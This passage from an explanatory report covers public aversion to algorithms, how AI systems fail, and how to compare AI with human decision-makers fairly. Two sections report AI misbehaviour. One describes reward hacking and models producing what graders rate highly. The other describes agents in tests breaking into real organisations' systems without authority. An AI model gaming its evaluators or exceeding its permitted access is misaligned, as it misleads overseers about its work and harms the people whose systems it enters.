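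These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also preferred the model, or were indifferent, if they had not seen it perform. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing participants any results beforehand. 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% bet on it over their own. People therefore tend to favour an algorithm whose mistakes they have not seen, especially over a stranger's judgement. They may initially expect more of it than any forecaster could deliver, which would help explain why they favour it at first and are disappointed later.

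Even people who appreciate algorithms may rely on them too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice averaged the guesses of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it. When Logg and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 70 national security professionals, these experts largely ignored advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. With the algorithm's advice available, they made less accurate forecasts than members of the public did. This result may not show how much professionals rely on AI in their daily work, because three forecasts in an online survey carry none of the consequences of that work.

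### What people believe machines cannot do

One explanation for aversion is that people think machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 400 people about either a psychologist or an algorithm that judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the algorithm at 4.5 and in the psychologist at 5.0. Others read that accuracy had risen over the year from 60% to 70% and then to 80%. Their trust in the algorithm was higher, at 5.0, while trust in the psychologist was unchanged. Participants apparently assumed that a psychologist would learn but needed evidence that an algorithm could.

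People who doubt that AI can learn from its mistakes may be right about a particular system, such as medical AI that its developer has locked so that it doesn't change with use. But a psychologist who never finds out which assessments were wrong also has little to learn from. Patients can get a better idea of whether a system will improve by asking how often its developer checks and updates it.

Patients may also worry that a machine will overlook what is special about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique than others. This concern did not cause resistance when the care was described as personalised, when AI only supported a human provider's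 decision, or when the patient was someone else.

The last of these results is hard to explain as a judgement about machines, because a stranger is just as likely to be an unusual patient whom AI might handle badly. People seem to worry because they see their own case as special. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied to critics in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they did not mean patients refuse AI whatever its merits. Patients may weigh their reluctance against other considerations, so a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh it.

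Patients may also overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 people. It traces part of the resistance to medical AI to the feeling that algorithms are a "black box", and another part to an illusion of understanding how doctors reach their decisions. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but a patient who finds them convincing still does not know how often such diagnoses are right.

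Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. Castelo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks than with objective ones, and Reich and colleagues repeated the comparison. On a scale where 0 meant trusting only the human, 50 no preference and 100 only the algorithm, people averaged 34 for recommending treatment for a disease and 26 for predicting personality traits, so they preferred the human for both. This seems to conflict with the dating experiment, where people gave more weight to an algorithm on a very subjective question. However, the human alternatives there were ordinary participants, while Reich and colleagues offered a doctor or a psychologist. People's apparent attitudes toward algorithms may therefore partly reflect what they think of the person the algorithm would replace.

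Some objections may have little to do with accuracy. Bigman and Gray stated their conclusion in the title of a 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. In a 2019 paper, Young and Monroe linked people's acceptance of an AI's actions in moral dilemmas to whether they think it has a mind. Someone who objects to machines making moral decisions might let software estimate each patient's chance of survival but not let it choose who gets the last intensive-care bed.

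### Obvious mistakes

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* that errors even people with little expertise can confidently recognise put participants off more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. This held in an estimation task and in a reasoning task with an LLM. Participants also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the machine. Some of what researchers have called algorithm aversion may therefore be an ordinary reaction to obvious incompetence.

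That reaction can mislead people about LLMs. Someone who cannot do simple arithmetic probably cannot do a company's accounts, but an LLM may fail at an easy task and succeed at a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern makes people less willing to use a tool. The 577 American participants saw ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

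Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. This may be consistent with the findings of Müller-Trede and colleagues, who varied how easy a mistake was to notice. Participants in the diagram experiment learned of every failure, so mistakes on simple and complex diagrams were about equally visible.

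The bids do not suggest that people overreacted to additional failures. If the tool had kept succeeding as often as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. People were cautious from the start, perhaps because they doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Anthis and colleagues did not include a human alternative, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have forgiven a human's failures more readily.

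People may also reject advice because of what following it would involve, such as accusing someone of lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines, along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector, and asked them to judge whether each account was true. Participants followed the detector more when it was right 89% of the time than when it was right 54% of the time. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially if the verdict was that the writer was lying.

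A moderate answer is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. This may explain part of the pattern, but not the extra resistance to accusations. The researchers suggest that participants overestimated their own ability to detect lies, and that people generally assume honesty and are wary of the consequences of accusing someone. Their reluctance would be sensible if a false accusation did more harm than a missed lie. But it did not make their judgements more accurate, and it either worsened the machine's performance or left it unchanged.

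### How common aversion is

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, show that people's preference for humans or machines depends heavily on the setting. Both express this preference as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. A negative value here means people preferred humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tested the idea that people favour AI only if it seems more capable than a person and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. They combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated each setting on both points, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. With eight extreme results removed, the averages were:

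| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, for example, but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI does this at least as well as people. The table gives only averages. In a new setting where AI seemed capable and the task impersonal, the researchers would expect the preference to fall between −0.14 and +0.67 four times out of five, so people might still slightly prefer a human.

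The pattern also does not prove that making a service feel more personal would make people more willing to accept AI. The settings differed in many ways besides the two the coders rated, and people may disagree about whether a task is personal. As MIT Sloan points out, a recruiter may regard sorting résumés as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal. The meta-analysis includes the experiments on algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and medical AI described above, so it does not independently confirm them. Its newest articles date from 2022, before most people had used an LLM.

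*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, someone rating a human would give a higher score than someone rating AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Reactions were most negative towards robots, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business. Aversion was weaker in more realistic studies. It has also declined over the years, especially in judgements of competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

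An average near zero can result from strong preferences in opposite directions, as the table shows. It is also compatible with the surveys in which fewer than one in ten Americans would give AI the final say on parole or hiring, because many of the experiments only asked people to rate a service or use a piece of advice.

### Reactions when AI causes harm

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how the public reacts when medical care injures a patient, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, if AI had been involved than if a doctor had acted alone. They reacted less harshly if the doctor had worked closely with the AI and combined its output with an independent assessment.

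These reactions could discourage hospitals from adopting safer systems. Suppose a hospital injures ten patients a year through misdiagnosis, and 20% of them complain. AI reduces the injuries to six, but 40% of those patients complain. The hospital now harms four fewer people a year but receives slightly more complaints. Its managers also have a reason to exaggerate doctors' involvement, though that involvement benefits patients only if the doctors correct errors.

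Distrust can make a system perform worse. Cambridge Judge Business School also reports on an experiment by Reis and colleagues (2026), in which people described symptoms for a fictional medical case. Those who believed they were writing to a chatbot gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. A chatbot that does well on complete case notes may therefore give worse advice to real patients. Kim, who worked on both projects, attributes the poorer descriptions to distrust, though people may also be used to typing short queries into computers.

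### When rejecting better advice is a mistake

Participants in the admissions experiment wanted to earn money, and most of those who bet on their own forecasts could expect to earn less by doing so. Preferring the worse forecaster is a mistake when only accuracy matters and the evidence applies to the case. A patient may also want to talk to someone. If she prefers a doctor for that reason, knowing that a system is more accurate, she has not misjudged the evidence, but she is accepting a higher risk of error.

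It is harder to judge a patient who cares only about the right diagnosis but rejects the more accurate system because she suspects that her case is unlike the cases it learned from. She could be right. Suppose 2% of patients have some unusual feature that confuses the system:

| | Share of patients | System correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| Unusual patients | 2% | 60% | 75% |
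| All patients | 100% | 92.3% | 87.7% |

The system is better overall, but an unusual patient should choose the doctor. The overall figures hide this because so few patients are unusual.

She also has to consider how likely she is to be one of the unusual patients. The system is five percentage points better than the doctor for ordinary patients and 15 points worse for unusual ones, so she should choose the doctor only if the chance that she is unusual exceeds 25%. Feeling different is weak evidence, because many ordinary patients feel that way too. If 20 of 1,000 patients were unusual, and all of them and half of the 980 ordinary patients felt different, 510 patients would have that feeling. Her chance of being unusual would be only about 4%, so she should follow the system.

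A specific fact about her could change the answer. Suppose her records show an earlier operation that half of the unusual patients have had but only 1% of the ordinary ones. Among 1,000 patients, about ten unusual and ten ordinary people would have had it, so her chance of being unusual would be about 50%. On average, the system would be right about such patients 76.5% of the time and the doctor 81.5%, so it would be reasonable for her to choose the doctor.

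She would still need some reason to think the doctor handles cases like hers better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants in the admissions experiments thought people were better than the model at detecting exceptions, but this was a belief, not a measured ability. A doctor who has rarely seen her condition may do no better than software with equally little exposure to it. If the doctor were right about only 55% of unusual patients, she should follow the system even if she were certain her case was unusual.

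Few patients could find these figures on their own, but she can ask the hospital whether anyone tested the system on people who have had her operation, how many there were, and how often the system and the doctors were wrong about them. If nobody has, the system's overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would judge her case, and she has good reason to prefer a specialist who has treated many such people. If she only has a sense that no machine could understand her case, the system's better record should count for more than that feeling.

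## How AI systems fail, and which beliefs about their limits are true

A patient deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to know which cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. She will hear conflicting beliefs about AI. Many people think it makes things up, cannot reason and does not know when it is wrong. Some consider it biased and others objective. Some of these beliefs are no longer true of newer models, while others remain true because of how developers train and test the models. Most of the evidence concerns large language models.

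### Made-up answers

LLMs do make things up. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains them as the ordinary result of how developers train and grade models.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times, but no pattern reveals the birthday of someone the text hardly mentions. The model has still learned what a birthday looks like, so it can produce a date, which will probably be wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting true statements from false ones. A model that cannot tell them apart will produce some false ones.

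Most tests of AI models reward guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose two models both answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know," while the second guesses and gets six right. The second wins by 76 to 70 despite making 24 false statements. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first would win by 70 to 52. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the leading tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

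The penalty for a wrong answer could depend on what the answers are for. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. That penalty might suit questions about doses of medicine, while a smaller one would do for recipes.

Human preferences add to the problem. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind the raters like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so an invented answer can earn a higher reward than an honest "I don't know".

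Some researchers doubt that anyone can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input. The proof is a weaker reason for distrust than it seems. It covers all possible inputs, so it cannot show how often a model errs on the questions people ask. It also doesn't mean that a model has to state falsehoods, because a model that declined to answer would also fail to match the truth.

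The belief that AI makes things up is still true, but how often it does so depends on the model and the question. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* describes a study that tested 24 LLMs on 13,000 questions. The most recent models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but they had more trouble recognising a user's mistaken belief when the sentence began with "I believe that". The study included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so current models may do better. But mistakes remain common in longer work. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, which are LLMs that can operate software and carry out many steps on their own. In November 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that work the agents had apparently finished could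 still contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

The belief that AI does not know when it is wrong is only partly true. An LLM calculates a probability for each word it might produce next, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The type of question may explain part of the disagreement, since choosing between listed answers is simpler than writing a page of advice that may be only partly right.

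Even if a model's probabilities are informative, its readers usually see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People were also worse than the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, a difference the researchers call the discrimination gap.

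Developers can narrow these gaps. In a UC Irvine release (2025), Steyvers says that LLMs can give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The models in the study are now old, but readers probably still take a long, fluent answer as a sign of knowledge. This may help explain why so many heavy users act on AI answers without checking them.

A measure of a model's uncertainty can be useful even if the model makes no fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, but only 120 of the 200 in which it has the lowest confidence. If an office gave those 200 cases to its staff, the model would get 780 of the remaining 800 right, or 97.5%. Without a usable measure of uncertainty, the office could not tell which 200 cases to hand over.

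### Reasoning

The claim that AI cannot reason is the one newer models most clearly contradict, at least as a claim about what they can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

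*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a typical long task might involve debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. A model could not do this just by repeating text it remembers.

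Some critics who deny that AI reasons mean that it lacks experience of what it describes. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes an imaginary doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. Her explanations might persuade her patients until they learned what her knowledge was based on. The comparison is a good reason to look for errors where the written reports are misleading or incomplete, but it doesn't show that her diagnoses are wrong. To find out, a hospital would have to check them against those of doctors who have examined patients.

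Current models still do worse on tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from deciding parole, but in all three cases no program can check whether the answer is right.

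### Ability and reliability

An agent that can do a task once may not do it reliably. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model was first estimated to complete about half of tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes (its 50% time horizon). Its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, meaning it would still fail about one in five tasks of that length.

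METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about three to four hours, and the higher figure comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 50% estimate is very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

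The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the length of task that models can finish is still growing as fast as before, or slightly faster.

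An AI system with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. An employer could rely on it for the tasks it always completed, but would need to know in advance which ones they were, and the average success rate does not show that.

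Even 80% is far below what most people would accept for an important decision. A lender whose software got 80% of its cases right would make 200 mistakes in every 1,000 applications. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring it would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore does not cover the reliability that matters most for letting a system decide alone.

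METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. They mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises other differences that METR has acknowledged, including that none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents and few punish mistakes. An official deciding a benefit claim, by contrast, may have to question a claimant who disputes the records, and one mistake may cost the claimant a month's rent.

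Results from AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take staff about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart would put these task lengths 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, agents would manage tasks only a quarter or a third as long as the extrapolations suggest.

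The companies' own figures also show improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing some of the software that runs it, so how well an agent monitors training is a poor guide to how well it writes that software.

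### Small errors over many steps

An AI agent that handles a benefit claim may have to find documents, copy figures, apply rules and write a letter. Suppose a claim takes 100 independent steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete about 37% of claims without an error. At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 90%. To complete 99%, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

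This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and both assumptions can be wrong. Suppose that 1% of claims arrive in a format the agent can't read, and that it gets every step wrong on those claims and every step right on the rest. It then gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of claims. Agents can also correct their own errors. If an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong noticed and fixed nine in ten of its errors, it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. The arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that long tasks are beyond AI, and METR's results show that agents complete many of them.

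It does show why people should be wary of extrapolating from a short demonstration. An early mistake can also affect everything that follows. If the agent misreads the date a claimant lost her job, it may apply every rule correctly and still wrongly refuse her claim.

### Unfamiliar cases

It can be hard to notice when a classifier is unreliable on cases unlike its training data. A lender might train one on the records of employees with monthly salaries, then use it on delivery-app workers whose earnings vary from day to day. The classifier will still produce a score for them, and the loan officer can't tell from the score that the training data included few such applicants.

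LLMs learn from far more varied material, so fewer cases are entirely new to them, but their training is uneven. Newsroom America explains that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. This works best when software can check the answers immediately. It is harder to use when people disagree about what counts as success or learn the result only years later, as they often do with loans and parole. Uneven training may explain why models do worse on messy tasks, but those tasks might be harder even with equal training.

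### Pursuing the wrong goal

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train a system to achieve something easier to measure. A benefits office might want correct decisions but reward its software for decisions that nobody appeals. The software could then score better while making worse decisions, by refusing the claimants who are least likely to appeal, such as people too ill to fill in the appeal form.

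The LLM that guesses on tests has the same fault, since its developers wanted a truthful model but rewarded only correct answers. METR checks its agents' work for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task properly. More capable models still have this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's early judgement, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable system will serve the intended goal better.

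### Bias and objectivity

An AI system can be objective in the sense that it treats identical cases alike and still be biased. If developers fit a scoring formula to past decisions that treated one group unfairly, the formula will consistently repeat that unfairness. Measuring this bias means comparing error rates between groups.

LLMs may lack even the formula's consistency. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes evidence that the people who rate answers prefer ones that agree with them, so training can push a model towards agreeing with its user. A landlord and a tenant who each describe the same dispute to a chatbot may both conclude that the law is on their side. Neither has received an objective opinion, even though the chatbot has no stake in the outcome. People who turn to AI because it seems neutral can test this by describing the case from the other side and seeing whether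 the advice changes.

### Errors that systems share

A job applicant is usually safer from one employer's mistake because she can apply elsewhere. This protection depends on different employers making different mistakes. Suppose she applies for ten jobs and each employer wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants:

| | Good applicants wrongly rejected at least once | Good applicants wrongly rejected by all ten |
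|---|---|---|
| Each employer errs independently | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Five employers use one system, five use another, and the two err independently | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| All ten use the same system | 5% | 5% |

Good applicants receive an average of 0.5 wrongful rejections each in all three cases, so each employer's error rate looks the same. With a single system, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are get rejected by every employer. If ten rejections leave someone unemployed, they do much more than ten times the harm of one.

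The first row is an ideal that human recruiters do not reach either. If most of them distrust a long career gap, the same applicants will be rejected repeatedly even when no software is involved. A fair comparison would measure both how many mistakes recruiters make and how much those mistakes overlap.

Buying from different suppliers may offer less protection than the second row suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found across three datasets that more accurate LLMs tend to make similar mistakes. If the second system in the example rejected half of the good applicants whom the first rejected, 2.5% of good applicants would fail with all ten employers, ten times as many as if the systems erred independently. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes in total, while a good applicant rejected by one system becomes more likely to be rejected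 by the others.

Some groups may suffer more from this than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that biases shared between LLMs lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring, where every employer rejects the same person. An employer that examined only its own software could miss this, because the harm depends on what other employers use.

Shared errors also weaken the popular safeguard of having one LLM check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that similar mistakes affect these checks. A second model can catch errors that only the first makes, but it may approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

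### Acting without permission

In 2026, AI companies disclosed another kind of failure, in which models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) links these and other hacking incidents to calls from the head of Anthropic for the whole industry to slow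 down.

The agents broke into a company's systems, which takes skill. They failed because they acted without authority, not because they were inaccurate. Suppose a lender tells an agent to confirm an applicant's income, and the agent finds her email password in a scanned document and reads her messages. It may report her income correctly, which would count as a success in a tally of false positives and false negatives. Improving the agent's accuracy would not prevent the intrusion, and a more capable agent could have more ways to intrude.

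These incidents happened in hacking tests, often with agents told to attack computers, so they are not evidence of how often an agent in a bank or benefits office would overstep its instructions. But they show that developers cannot rely on instructions, or on a test environment they believe is sealed, to keep a capable agent within its task. Even if an agent is allowed only to summarise files, the office therefore has to control which accounts it can open and where it can send information. Otherwise the agent could do serious harm without making any of the office's decisions.

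## What a fair comparison between AI and human decision-makers requires

To decide whether to use an AI system, a hospital needs to compare the system's failures with those of its doctors. This requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of the people who make the decision now, on the same cases and with the same information. Many claims that AI does better or worse than people rest on a weaker comparison.

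### Conditions of a fair test

Suppose a hospital wants software to identify urgent cases among patients arriving at its emergency department. For a fair comparison, the software and the doctors should be tested on the same patients. If a developer tests the software on textbook cases and compares its score with the doctors' record on busy Saturday nights, the software will look better than it is.

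The AI and the human decision-makers should also have the same information, though researchers can apply this condition too strictly. Doctors who get only a written summary can't see that a patient is pale and sweating, so the test measures who makes better use of the summary. A hospital considering the software also needs to know how it compares with doctors who can see the patient, because those are the doctors it would replace.

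A study comparing AI with emergency doctors can't use medical students in the doctors' place. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. Anyone reading a study of lending or parole software needs the same details.

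The standard of correctness has to be independent of both the AI and the people it is compared with. If a benefits office grades software against its officials' past decisions, the officials are right by definition, and the software counts as wrong whenever it corrects one of their mistakes. Later outcomes, or the judgment of specialists who have seen neither answer, would be a better standard.

Even then, one side may make fewer mistakes and the other less harmful ones. Among 1,000 people at the emergency department, 100 of whom are urgent cases, the results might be:

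| | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 2 | 90 | 90.8% |
| Doctors | 5 | 36 | 95.9% |

The doctors are more accurate, but the system finds three more urgent cases while raising 54 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra case found. The system is better only if a missed case does more harm than 18 false alarms. If the hospital counts a miss as 50 false alarms, the system's errors are equivalent to 190 false alarms and the doctors' to 286. If it counts a miss as ten, the totals are 110 for the system and 86 for the doctors, so the doctors' errors do less harm.

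The system may simply flag cases more readily than the doctors do, and staff can usually adjust that. Suppose they raised its threshold until it gave only 36 false alarms. If it then missed four urgent cases, it would be better than the doctors however the hospital weighed the errors. If it missed eight, the doctors would be better at that number of false alarms.

The test is also too small to settle the matter. The system missed two of 100 urgent cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, while the doctors' could be from 1.6% to 11%. The hospital would need several hundred urgent cases to be reasonably sure that the system misses fewer.

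### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with statistical prediction for over 70 years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and breaches of parole. In nearly all of them, a simple formula did at least as well as trained professionals.

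*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas and other fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than professionals. Depending on the cutoff used, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced professionals. The professionals did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, so more information does not always help people.

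In many of the studies, formulas and people performed about equally well, so the case for using formulas rests partly on their low cost. The formulas also depended on people for some of their information. For example, if a formula includes a patient's hostility, someone has to rate it.

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. An expert can take account of such a fact even when the formula doesn't include it. The studies suggest that experts also find exceptions where there are none, and that these mistakes usually lower their accuracy more than spotting real exceptions raises it.

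### Noise

The formulas do better partly because they are consistent, as in Goldberg's study, where formulas beat the clinicians they imitated. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. At one insurance company, underwriters priced the same customers independently. Executives expected any two quotes to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If two quotes average $10,000, a 55% difference means one is $7,250 and the other $12,750.

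These errors don't cancel out. The insurer loses money on the customer it undercharges, and the one it overcharges goes to a competitor.

The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 fictional cases. The average sentence was seven years, but the sentences that two randomly chosen judges gave for the same case typically differed by more than three and a half years. Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out that a single judge also treats similar cases differently from day to day.

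Statisticians often square each error when measuring accuracy, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. The average squared error equals the square of the bias (how far judgements are off on average) plus the square of the noise (how widely they scatter). Suppose judges' sentences for some crime are right on average but scatter by three years. Their average squared error is 0 + 9 = 9. A formula whose sentences are always one year too long has an error of 1 + 0 = 1, so it does better than the judges. If its sentences were always four years too long, its error would be 16, and the judges would do better.

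Some of the variation between judges may reflect honest disagreement about what a crime deserves, and in that case nobody can say how much of it is error. But a defendant's sentence still depends on which judge he gets. Variation also helps him much less than it helps a rejected job applicant, who can try another employer.

### Missing outcomes

Comparing software with judges is harder when the decision is whether to jail a defendant before trial. Courts record when a released defendant fails to appear, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have appeared. Researchers call this gap in the data "selective labels." The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis warns that judges and lenders may become too harsh because only their lenient mistakes come to light.

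Researchers could be unfair to judges if they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The judges may have jailed some defendants because of something missing from the data, such as their behaviour in the courtroom.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoided much of this problem. Using more than half a million New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, they trained a classifier to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date from the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. New York law at the time required judges to consider only that risk. The researchers then used the fact that some judges release more people than others despite being assigned similar cases.

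Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them miss court. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 800, and 125 miss court. The classifier then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 45 of those 100 missed court, the classifier would have released 800 people, of whom 105 missed court, compared with 125 for the stricter judge. The court recorded whether each of the 900 appeared, so this method doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done. It also compares the classifier and the stricter judge at the same release rate, so the classifier can't do better just by jailing more people.

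By this method, stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates by jailing only 48% as many additional people if they had jailed the riskiest defendants first. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released missed court.

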